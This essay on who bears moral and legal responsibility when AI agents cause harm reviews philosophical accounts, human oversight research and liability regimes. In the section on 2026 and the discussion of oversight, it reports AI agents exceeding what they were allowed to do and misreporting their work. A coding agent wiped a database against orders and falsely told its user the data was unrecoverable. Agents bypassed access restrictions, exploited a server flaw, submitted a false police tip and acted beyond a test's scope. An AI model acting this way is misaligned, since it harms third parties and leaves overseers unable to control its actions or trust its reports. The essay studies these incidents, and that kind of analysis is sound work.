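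An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it played no part, as the pharmacy's cleaner easily could. To count as an agent, a member of the network must regulate its own actions to some extent, interact with others and learn. The forecasting system meets these conditions, but the fridge does not. So Floridi, unlike Loh, allows some AI systems to bear responsibility.

He also wants everyone to know the rule in advance, and to know that everyone else knows it. Elena might then ring Tom a week before the holiday, and the shortage might never happen.

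Floridi borrows the third step from the training of neural networks, where "back propagation" sends information about an error backwards through the network. The comparison doesn't quite support him, because back propagation adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error, whereas Floridi makes every agent equally and maximally responsible.

His two legal examples raise a similar doubt. Dutch traffic rules let only two cyclists ride side by side, and in 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three cyclists who rode abreast responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right. In a 1931 case, a fourth ship had moored beside three others where the limit was three, and the court held only the fourth responsible because the others could not easily have moved. Floridi concludes that the procedure needs judgement. But in both cases the court was judging who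 could have prevented the problem, which is very close to the control condition.

The obvious objection is that holding everyone fully responsible is unfair. Priya followed a sensible policy, and it seems harsh to hold her fully responsible for a stranger's coma. Floridi replies that some responsibility is tragic, and that people are sometimes responsible for things they could not have avoided. In other cases, he argues, announcing the rule publicly makes up for some of the unfairness, because people know it before they act.

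A warning helps only those who can act on it. A cyclist can drop back when a third rider arrives, but Floridi admits in a footnote that defying a boss is harder for a young employee than for a successful executive. He also worries that cautious members will do all the adapting while reckless ones rely on them. His better defence is that he wants to prevent harm, not to punish. But he calls Priya "blameable", and if prevention is the aim, he could ask her to help fix the supply chain without doing so. Kiener's strict answerability would require nearly as much of her, provided that she already had a duty to guard against shortages, and would reserve blame for those at fault.

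### Co-agency and the demand to respond

Floridi assigns responsibility to each member of the network, whereas Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, look for it in the relations between members. They argue that rearranging the five traditional parts of responsibility will not be enough while we still have to check which capacities each party has. Loh's account of networks had relied on that check a year earlier.

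Coeckelbergh and Loh begin with the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom another person's "face" makes a demand on me before I have worked out who caused what. On this view, Elena is responsible because the man in intensive care is asking her why there was no insulin. They take from Bruno Latour the idea that people can also represent things that cannot speak for themselves. People might then be answerable *to* AI systems as well, but Coeckelbergh and Loh are unsure whether a machine could itself be responsible in any sense.

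Their account explains why it would be wrong for Elena simply to blame the wholesaler. It helps less with Tom, who never meets the patient and so never faces the demand. Coeckelbergh and Loh concede that an ethics of personal encounters does not easily extend to global problems. An AGI with hundreds of millions of users would pose such a problem.

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, discuss a composite case from child psychiatry. A boy called Noah learned to wash his hands during the COVID-19 pandemic, and over several years the habit became a compulsion. His family can try a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate and gently alerts him when his stress rises. Noah's washing has become almost automatic, and the wristband may learn to adjust its own thresholds, so the usual contrast between a person who decides and a device that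 merely reacts does not fit them well. Kropp and Renner call what Noah, his therapists and the wristband do together "co-agency", and argue that responsibility arises within it and does not belong to any one of them.

They recognise the danger that therapists, technicians and relatives will each assume somebody else is taking responsibility. They propose seven guidelines, including keeping the design open to revision, checking the data continually and watching for unintended effects. For instance, the wristband might prompt Noah to do calming exercises in the middle of a football match, or he might start avoiding every situation that sets it off.

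This is good advice for preventing harm. But if the wristband made Noah worse, his father would want to know who had approved it, and the idea of "co-agency" would not help him find out. Kropp and Renner come closer to an answer by observing that particular people, not AI systems, authorise the use of AI.

### Nyholm's view that people lead

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) agrees that people and machines act together, but thinks the people are in charge. A self-driving car pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and defers to whoever can take over or update it, but it cannot discuss the reasons for what it did. Nyholm compares it to a small child raking leaves because a parent asked. The child does most of the work, but the parent chose the task and supervises it. Similarly, if an adult and a child rob a bank together, we hold the adult responsible even if the child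 has the gun.

The robbery example makes the conclusion look too easy, because the adult wanted to rob the bank, while people who deploy AI systems seldom want the harm that follows. The example of raking leaves is a closer comparison. If the child breaks a neighbour's greenhouse with the rake, the parent has to answer for poor supervision, which is much less serious than smashing a greenhouse on purpose.

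Nyholm would identify which people lead by asking who can start or stop the system, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works. Two companies assigned responsibility differently after crashes in 2016. Google accepted "some responsibility" when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus, and promised to update the software. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and the man in the car was killed, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm finds this reasonable for a driver who is actively supervising. But Tesla also promised to improve the sensors, which had failed to spot the truck, so the company also seems responsible by Nyholm's criteria.

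He denies that unpredictability is an excuse, because someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine that they know behaves at random is responsible for the damage it causes. He accepts, however, that real responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of advanced robots altogether. The break-in at Hugging Face falls between these two cases, because OpenAI started the test and could stop it, but no person started the collaboration among the agents.

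### When everyone assumes someone else will check

Floridi warns that when responsibility spreads, "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He expects his rule to prevent this, because the more people are responsible for a harm, the more likely one of them is to call for caution. A recent experiment with AI agents gives some reason to doubt that.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked a single AI agent and a team of nine (a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model) to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents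 had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

Programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. But greater capability did not always make teams worse. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

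The coders tended to keep to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. That figure may be too high, because the AI system that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. The same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly on the news task.

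Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only some models. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder with the authority to change any file. The lead alone often helped, but less consistently. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of one model's teams above that of a single agent.

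This was not a full test of Floridi's procedure, because the coders did not go through repeated rounds of correction and all the models came from one company. Still, telling everyone that they are responsible seems to do little unless somebody also has the job of checking the overall result. Everyone in the pharmacy network could remain answerable for the shortage while one person had the job of making sure the village never ran out of insulin, and the power to overrule Tom's timetable. The Pentagon had an office for protecting civilians, but Erfan describes it as "gutted" by the time of the strike on Minab.

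### When most of the members are AI

Suppose the pharmacy chain replaces Priya and Tom with AI agents, then adds several hundred more to manage prices, suppliers and staff. Elena is now the only person between the wholesaler and the patient, and the village runs out of insulin again.

On Loh's account, Elena has the judgement that responsibility requires, but she has very little influence, so she bears only a little responsibility. No one bears responsibility for most of the harm unless the inquiry goes back to whoever decided to automate. Loh says a self-driving car cannot bear responsibility because better-qualified humans are available. This is an odd reason, because a trainee surgeon is still responsible for a mistake when a consultant is in the room, and an AI system should not become responsible merely because no humans are available.

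Floridi does not divide responsibility, so adding several hundred members to the network would not reduce anyone's share. But Elena would then be fully responsible for the combined effect of agents she has never dealt with, unless she fell under the exception for those who could not have helped. His cycle of correction might work better, since engineers could retrain the agents after each shortage. But calling the agents "responsible" does not seem to add anything to saying that somebody had fixed them.

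Coeckelbergh and Loh's view requires only that one person hear the patient's demand. Elena hears it, though she may be unable to explain the shortage or prevent the next one. Kropp and Renner would look for the people who authorised the agents. They also rely on the claim that people can change technology but technology cannot change itself, which is no longer true because AI systems now write code for other AI systems.

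Nyholm would hold the chain's directors responsible, because they set the agents' goals and can switch them off. After three years, however, switching them off might close every pharmacy for a month, so the directors would hardly dare to use the control they have in theory. They would still be responsible for making the chain so dependent on the agents.

One could also hold the chain responsible, as a hybrid collective agent with both people and machines as members. Loh discusses F. Allan Hanson's defence of this idea. If two people plan a murder and one chases the victim into the path of a car, Hanson holds the combination of people and car responsible. But he requires the collective to have at least one human member, because intentions need a will. Loh objects that this requirement brings back the individual capacities Hanson wanted to do without.

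List's test for companies is more promising, because it depends on whether the whole can judge moral reasons, get the information it needs and control what it does. Road traffic fails the test because it has no way of deciding anything. A pharmacy chain might pass, even with hardly any people in it. The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner have proposed holding some human-machine associations liable as a whole, which could at least get the patient compensation. It is more doubtful that the chain could also give him a truthful explanation, because its agents would have to report their own reasons better than current models do.

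## What happens to human responsibility when work is handed to AI

The four views disagree partly about how much people who hand work to AI still control and know about what happens, which is a question of fact. If they control and know enough, others can fairly hold them responsible. Otherwise, blaming them is unjust, even if the victims badly need someone to blame.

The presence of a person does little to show that a system is under meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions an operator whose whole task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". That operator affects the outcome without any way of judging whether it should happen.

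### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed on the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supply one by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's theory that responsible agents respond to reasons. They propose two necessary conditions:

1. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons (the tracking condition).
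2. At least one of those people must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may hold them responsible for those effects (the tracing condition).

Tracking depends on what the system would do in a different situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Likewise, a weapon that has never hit a child tracks its commander's reasons only if it would hold fire when children were present.

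The other condition is named after tracing, which means holding someone responsible for a harm they could not control when it happened, because of an earlier choice they did control. Lauwaert and Oimann's example of the driver with epilepsy relied on the same idea. With an AI system, someone else, such as a designer or an inspector, may have made the earlier choice.

Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they had too little training. Together, the programmers and commanders have the understanding that the tracing condition requires, but no one person has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility gap here. That seems too quick, because somebody decided how much training the commanders would get, and when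 control is missing, there is often someone who should have supplied it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves hold that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They imagine a car that can normally finish a whole trip by itself, which the manufacturer emphasises in its advertising. The driver must still stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds, but the car does not check whether they are paying attention. The driver has full authority over the car, but psychologists would need to determine whether they also have the ability to control it.

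### How well people supervise machines

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a very reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

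Professionals, too, can follow wrong suggestions they think come from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

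These radiologists had the training and the authority to disagree, so formally they were in control. A patient could fairly complain to a radiologist who missed a visible tumour. But if most qualified people make the same mistake under the same arrangement, the hospital that chose the arrangement bears more responsibility than any one of them.

Supervising an AI agent is harder than reading a mammogram. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual obstacles for human operators, who have limited information and little time and tend to passively accept whatever the system proposes. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that a supervisor may be ineffective if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. An agent's mistakes may also be spread over thousands of steps.

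### When the system is better than its supervisor

Suppose an AI system judges whether bridge designs are safe and is right 99 times in 100. Mara, the engineer who must approve them, is right 90 times in 100. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 108 designs in every 1,000. The system will be right in about 99 of those cases and Mara in about 9. If she overrules it every time they disagree, she will be wrong 11 times in 12.

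A sensible engineer in this position would learn to defer, and then her signature would mean nothing. But Mara's judgement is still useful, because she disagrees with the system about 9 of the 10 designs in 1,000 that it gets wrong. If she sends all 108 disputed designs for a slower, independent review, the reviewers could catch nearly all of the system's mistakes. So a supervisor who is worse than the system can still exercise real control, provided that she makes different mistakes and somebody competent can settle the disputes.

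With a superintelligence, both assumptions may fail. If Mara could judge the designs no better than chance, her disagreement would carry no information, and no human reviewer could settle the matter either. People might use a second AI system as the reviewer, but they would need a reason to trust it.

Greater capability could still help with tracking, because a system that understood moral reasons well might respond to them better than today's systems do. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably", and this gets harder to show as the system becomes more capable than the people examining it. Greater capability undermines the tracing condition more directly, because eventually nobody may understand what the system can do.

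Someone may still be responsible when a system is not under meaningful human control. A developer who releases a system that no one understands fails the tracing condition, and may deserve blame for that failure. Meaningful human control is therefore a good test of whether people control a system, but a much less reliable test of whether they have an excuse.

### Setting the terms in advance

If nobody can supervise an agent step by step, perhaps people can control it by deciding beforehand how it should act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this idea with a researcher whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. She could approve each reply, but then she might as well write them herself. If she only looks at overall patterns, she may notice problems too late. Over one week, the secretary declines several meetings, each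 for a decent reason. Most of the people it turns down are her students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she would never have agreed to refuse them so often.

Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It would state the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects records of what the agent did, revises the agenda and repeats the process. After the bad week, she might add that supervising students takes priority over talking to journalists.

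They argue that doing this properly is how she fulfils her duty to guard against harm. If the secretary then sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, she need not have foreseen that particular message. She must answer for whether her agenda and inspections were good enough, and she may deserve blame if they were careless. If the agenda was sound but the product failed to follow it, the provider must also answer for the failure, but this does not reduce her responsibility.

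The proposal also strengthens Kiener's case for strict moral answerability. Shoemaker objects that a person cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to prevent. Kiener replies by distinguishing the chance to act at the moment of harm from the earlier chance to take precautions against harm of that type. The researcher had the earlier chance even if she could not have predicted the leak. This reply is convincing for leaked manuscripts, which any research leader knows to worry about, but harder to apply to a type of harm nobody had thought of.

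The main difficulty is inspection, because a person who can't stay alert while watching an agent may not do much better reading its records. Baum and colleagues accept that the whole process could come to be done only for show. The records may also mislead. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an incident in 2025 in which a coding agent on the platform Replit wiped a database while under orders to change nothing. The agent then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself.

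Baum and colleagues also leave out cases with several agents, several supervisors, or an institution as supervisor. An AGI deployed by a company would usually involve all three. They admit that current systems do not seem to meet their requirements, and conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses until systems do. If that is right, anyone who goes ahead is already answerable for that decision, which favours the view that human responsibility is enough.

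### Delegation and dishonesty

People sometimes prefer not to know exactly what will happen. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting ten sixes earned them 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them. The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and produced almost the same results.

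| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. The effect is real, since the main findings held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead of how many people were honest. But the figure for the dial doesn't show that 85% of people made a considered decision to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time.

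When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions were dishonest. People asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents in the die game, and only slightly more in a similar experiment about declaring income for tax. But the machines complied much more often. When asked to cheat fully, human agents did so roughly 25 to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models did so about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

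Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The difference still matters for responsibility. A clerk can refuse a dishonest order, so if the clerk obeys, both the clerk and the person who gave the order have done wrong. If an obedient machine replaces the clerk, only the person who gave the order has made a choice, and that person is, if anything, more clearly responsible.

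A person who turns a dial to "maximize profit" in a game about reporting dice rolls also knows quite well what will follow. The vague instruction gives them an excuse, but it doesn't take away their control or knowledge. These experiments therefore support the view that human responsibility is enough, at least where the task is simple. The researchers also asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the experiments do not show that people felt less responsible.

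Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which a group loses money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Groups cooperated more when participants chose an artificial agent to play for them, perhaps because they could not change their minds halfway through. Advice from AI had a worse effect in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021). Advice from the early model GPT-2 that encouraged lying made people lie more, even when they knew a machine had written it, while advice that encouraged honesty had no effect.

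### Whom people blame

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human who had done the same job, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they gave humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as duties to make sure that things go well.

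A later series of three studies by Lima and colleagues, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), gives some reason to doubt that blaming an AI system takes an equal amount of blame off its developer. Among 1,153 participants, those who considered an outcome more unfair or harmful blamed designers and users more, but blamed the AI system little or no more. People seem to judge machines and their makers by somewhat different standards. This evidence is only indirect, however, and a company might still shift some of the blame by encouraging the public to see its product as an independent agent.

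Users may find it harder to shift responsibility to an AI than to a human adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could punish others for selfish decisions. Participants punished less harshly when the decision-maker had received selfish advice, and it made no difference whether the adviser was human or AI. However, they considered people who had followed an AI more responsible than people who had followed a human.

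Sometimes the blame falls on a human operator who hardly deserves it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand because of the automation, and they had to take control during an emergency.

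Medsker and Virmani give a more recent example. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a billing service. It deleted the service's live environment to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called the incident "user error" because an engineer had overly broad permissions.

Medsker and Virmani go too far when they reply that no human could have prevented the failure. The engineer probably could not have interrupted the agent, but somebody could have restricted its permissions, and Amazon already required two people to approve such changes but had never applied that rule to AI agents. The case is therefore poor evidence for the view that no one would be responsible. It better supports the network view, on which we should look at everyone involved before deciding that the person directly using the AI is responsible.

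Companies often respond to worries about AI by promising that a human will review its decisions. Medsker and Virmani argue that the review is genuine only if the reviewer knows why the agent proposed an action and whether it can be reversed, has time to think, and can refuse in a way the agent cannot bypass. Without these conditions, the main effect of the promise is to settle in advance who will be blamed.

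### What happened in 2026

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form indicating it might have information about the case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

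CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip was sent, and the police had not noticed it themselves. They complained that they had heard nothing for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026).

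The control condition is easily met here, because people at Anthropic chose the task and connected the model to live websites. Anyone could have predicted that an agent trying out random web pages would eventually submit a form it shouldn't, even though nobody could have predicted a tip about this murder. The delay is more worrying, because a developer that takes weeks to learn what its agent did cannot stop the agent, warn the victim or correct the harm in the meantime. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent those weeks on a false lead.

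Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the case as part of a wider pattern. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

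Anthropic's search for serious incidents shows how much there is to supervise. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and had Claude review them. The search found no other case as severe. One person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 380 years of full-time work. Anthropic's knowledge of what its models have done therefore now depends largely on one of those models.

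In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice, and that the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The institute has since changed that practice. Because of these results and the break-in at Hugging Face, anyone who runs a similar test now has less excuse for not knowing the risks.

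Anthropic and the institute tightened their tests only after something had gone wrong. Waiting until then may be good enough while the harm is small, as it was in Philadelphia, but a much more capable system could do serious damage in 81 days.

Whoever released such a system after these warnings would have to answer for that decision, which again favours the view that human responsibility is enough. But once the system was running, the people nominally supervising it could have very little control, and in their case the view that no one would be responsible is more plausible.

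### Evidence that would help to settle the dispute

Researchers could test how well people control AI agents by planting serious errors in the agents' work and measuring what share of them trained supervisors catch. They would need to vary how far the agent outperforms the supervisor, and give supervisors the time and information they would have in a real job. If good tools let people catch most errors even when the agent was much better than they were, the case for human responsibility would be much stronger. If people missed most errors under every arrangement, it would be unfair to blame individual supervisors, though their employers would still have to explain why they used the agents.

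To test whether a model's harms are foreseeable, a developer could list the harms it expects before release, from broad types ("submits forms it should not") to particular cases ("sends false information to the police"), and file the list with an outside body. After a year, that body could compare the list with what had happened. If nearly every incident fell under one of the broad types, developers could not plausibly call the harms unforeseeable. A long run of serious incidents that matched nothing on any developer's list would be the best evidence so far for a real responsibility gap.

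The experiments on blame also need a more direct test. Researchers could describe the same accident to different groups, calling the AI system a tool to one and an independent agent to another, then ask each group how much of a real sum of money the developer should pay in compensation.

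## How moral responsibility is turned into legal liability

A judge can decide how much a developer should pay after an accident without deciding how much blame the developer deserves. Lawmakers have good reasons to keep the two questions separate. An injured person needs money for treatment now, while an argument about blame may last for years. Courts also have to work with the evidence people can produce, so someone who deserves blame may pay nothing because nobody can prove what they knew. And a verdict is of little use against someone with no money or insurance.

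Criminal law depends more on blame than civil law does. Serious crimes usually require proof that the accused intended harm or knowingly took an unreasonable risk, because a conviction condemns the person as well as punishing them. An order to pay compensation need not condemn anyone. Lawmakers can therefore require compensation for people harmed by AI even if Matthias is right that in some cases no one deserves blame.

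Liability can also discourage people from answering for what they did. Motor insurers often tell customers not to admit fault after a crash. The insurer of Kiener's lorry driver might pay the parents promptly and advise him never to speak to them.

### Four forms of liability

Suppose a plant nursery uses an AI agent to run its greenhouses. One night, to save a crop of orchids from insects, the agent combines two approved treatments in a way nobody has tried before. The fumes damage the lungs of Ruth, who lives across the lane, and kill the bees in a commercial beekeeper's hives. The police close the lane for two days, which costs a florist €6,000 in sales.

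Ruth could first claim that somebody was negligent. Negligence law holds that people should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It comes closest to the control and knowledge conditions, since a careful defendant does not have to pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Courts generally ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. That helps Ruth, because anyone could foresee that an agent in charge of chemicals might release harmful fumes. But if the developer and the nursery took every reasonable precaution, her claim fails. As Beckers and Teubner (2023) write in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, "No one is liable for mere machine failure" when the people involved have done their duty.

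Product liability rests on the idea that a company that profits from selling something should be responsible for its safety. Ruth would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but she would have to prove that the agent was defective. A defect is easy to prove in a thermostat that sticks, but the agent did what people bought it to do, which was to find new ways of protecting plants. It might also cause fewer accidents than human gardeners. A court could say that the agent should have had a rule against untested mixtures, but nobody could write every such rule for an AGI that worked in every field.

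Under strict liability, Ruth would not need to show carelessness. Courts and legislators have traditionally applied it to things like explosives and dangerous animals, on the principle that someone who creates an unusual danger for their own purposes should pay for the harm it causes. Product liability is often strict too, but it requires a defect. A strict rule for AI would solve the problem of foresight, but Ruth would still have to prove causation. If the agents of a chemical supplier and a heating company had also changed settings that night, she might be unable to show whose change produced the fumes.

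Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee's. Whoever gains from handing over work should bear the risk that it is done badly. If a gardener had carelessly mixed the treatments, the nursery would have to pay Ruth even if it had trained him perfectly. But the nursery is vicariously liable only if the gardener committed a wrong, and the law does not treat an AI agent as capable of committing one. The nursery could therefore avoid this liability by replacing the gardener with an AI agent, even if the agent made the same mistake.

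That result is very hard to defend, because the nursery gets the same benefit from the work, Ruth has the same injury, and she had no say in who or what did the gardening.

### The user pays for an assistant's mistakes

Beckers and Teubner propose three liability regimes, depending on whether an algorithm acts for someone, works closely with people, or interacts mainly with other algorithms. They think no single rule would suit every kind of AI. They also reject a separate rule for each device, because a patient hurt by a hospital's algorithm should not get less protection than a pedestrian just because politicians worry more about cars.

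A dispute over a computer called K1 illustrates the rule for assistants. K1 searched online sources to gauge investors' mood and predict the price of US stock futures. It did well in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading. On 14 February 2018, the Hong Kong tycoon Samathur Li lost more than $20 million because of a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. Li sued the investment broker, Costa, for $23 million.

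If Costa broke a broker's ordinary duties, existing law is enough. If not, Beckers and Teubner would treat K1 as Costa's agent and apply vicarious liability under five conditions:

1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to make its own decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain.
4. Its action breaches a duty of care under a contract or under tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contracts.
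5. The action caused the loss.

Costa then pays, as the user who gave K1 the work. Li, as Costa's client, does not count as the user. Li could also recover purely financial losses, which strict liability often excludes. Beckers and Teubner think that strict liability would also be too broad, because K1 caused every losing trade and Costa would have to pay for them all. Under their rule, Costa pays only for losses from K1's wrongful decisions.

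The rule closes the loophole that let the nursery escape liability. Morally, it fits the view that human responsibility is enough, because the person who delegated the work answers for it. But it also partly draws on the view that machines could be responsible, since a court has to find that K1 acted wrongfully. Beckers and Teubner would give algorithms a limited legal capacity for this purpose, far short of full legal personhood.

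It is unclear what would make K1's decision wrongful. Beckers and Teubner treat the stop-loss order as unlawful, but even good traders lose money. A court could compare K1 with a careful human broker, but then an AGI that outperformed every broker might almost never breach its duty, even if it made an error that any similar system would have avoided. If the court instead compared K1 with the best available system, users might have to pay damages for relying on last year's version.

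The third condition could also hurt the people the rule is meant to help. Li would have to hope that nobody could explain K1's decision, because if an expert explained it during the trial, Li's claim against the user might fail and he would have to start again against a programmer. It would be better to make the user pay Li whether or not the decision can be explained, and let the user recover the money from a careless programmer.

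A common objection is that the rule is unfair to users, who did not design the algorithm and cannot change it. Beckers and Teubner reply that users create a risk of their own by delegating the task. Manufacturers create the separate risks of building and monitoring the algorithm, and product liability still applies to those.

This is a good reply when the user is a broker who charges for the service and can buy insurance. It is much less convincing when the user is a pensioner whose AI agent defames an employee of her electricity supplier while arguing with the company. She may not have known this could happen, while the developer can study millions of similar conversations, update the model and spread the cost over all its customers. A fairer rule would make business users pay for their agents' mistakes and make the developer pay when the user is an ordinary consumer.

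### Members of a network pay their share

Beckers and Teubner use the Panama Papers, an investigation into tax practices by an international consortium of journalists, as their example of hybrids of people and machines. The journalists used software to label, sort and select documents from an enormous collection. Beckers and Teubner imagine that the journalists accuse an innocent party of wrongdoing. In this scenario, the software worked as intended and the journalists checked its output diligently, so nobody can identify a single wrongful act.

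Their "enterprise liability" would apply when an unlawful decision caused damage, but people and algorithms had worked so closely together that nobody could attribute the decision to either. The law would treat the wrong as an act of the whole association of people and algorithms. Because the association has no money of its own, its members would pay according to their "network share", which depends on how much they benefit from and control the network.

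Suppose the false accusation costs an innocent company €10 million. Beckers and Teubner do not say how to weigh benefit against control, so this example gives them equal weight:

payment = loss × (share of benefit + share of control) ÷ 2

All the figures are illustrative, and the journalists count as part of the news organisation.

| Member | Share of benefit | Share of control | Network share | Payment |
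|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software producer | 50% | 40% | 45% | €4.5 million |
| News organisation | 30% | 40% | 35% | €3.5 million |
| Programming contractor | 10% | 20% | 15% | €1.5 million |
| Software reseller | 10% | 0% | 5% | €0.5 million |

The innocent company could normally claim the full €10 million from the producer instead of collecting four payments. The producer would then recover €5.5 million from the others. If the news organisation went bankrupt after paying only €500,000, the producer would bear the missing €3 million and end up paying €7.5 million.

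However, Beckers and Teubner justify making one member pay first by pointing to networks that a company coordinates centrally through contracts. In a looser network, each member would be liable only for its own share, and the innocent company would lose the €3 million. Who pays first can therefore matter more to a victim than how liability is shared.

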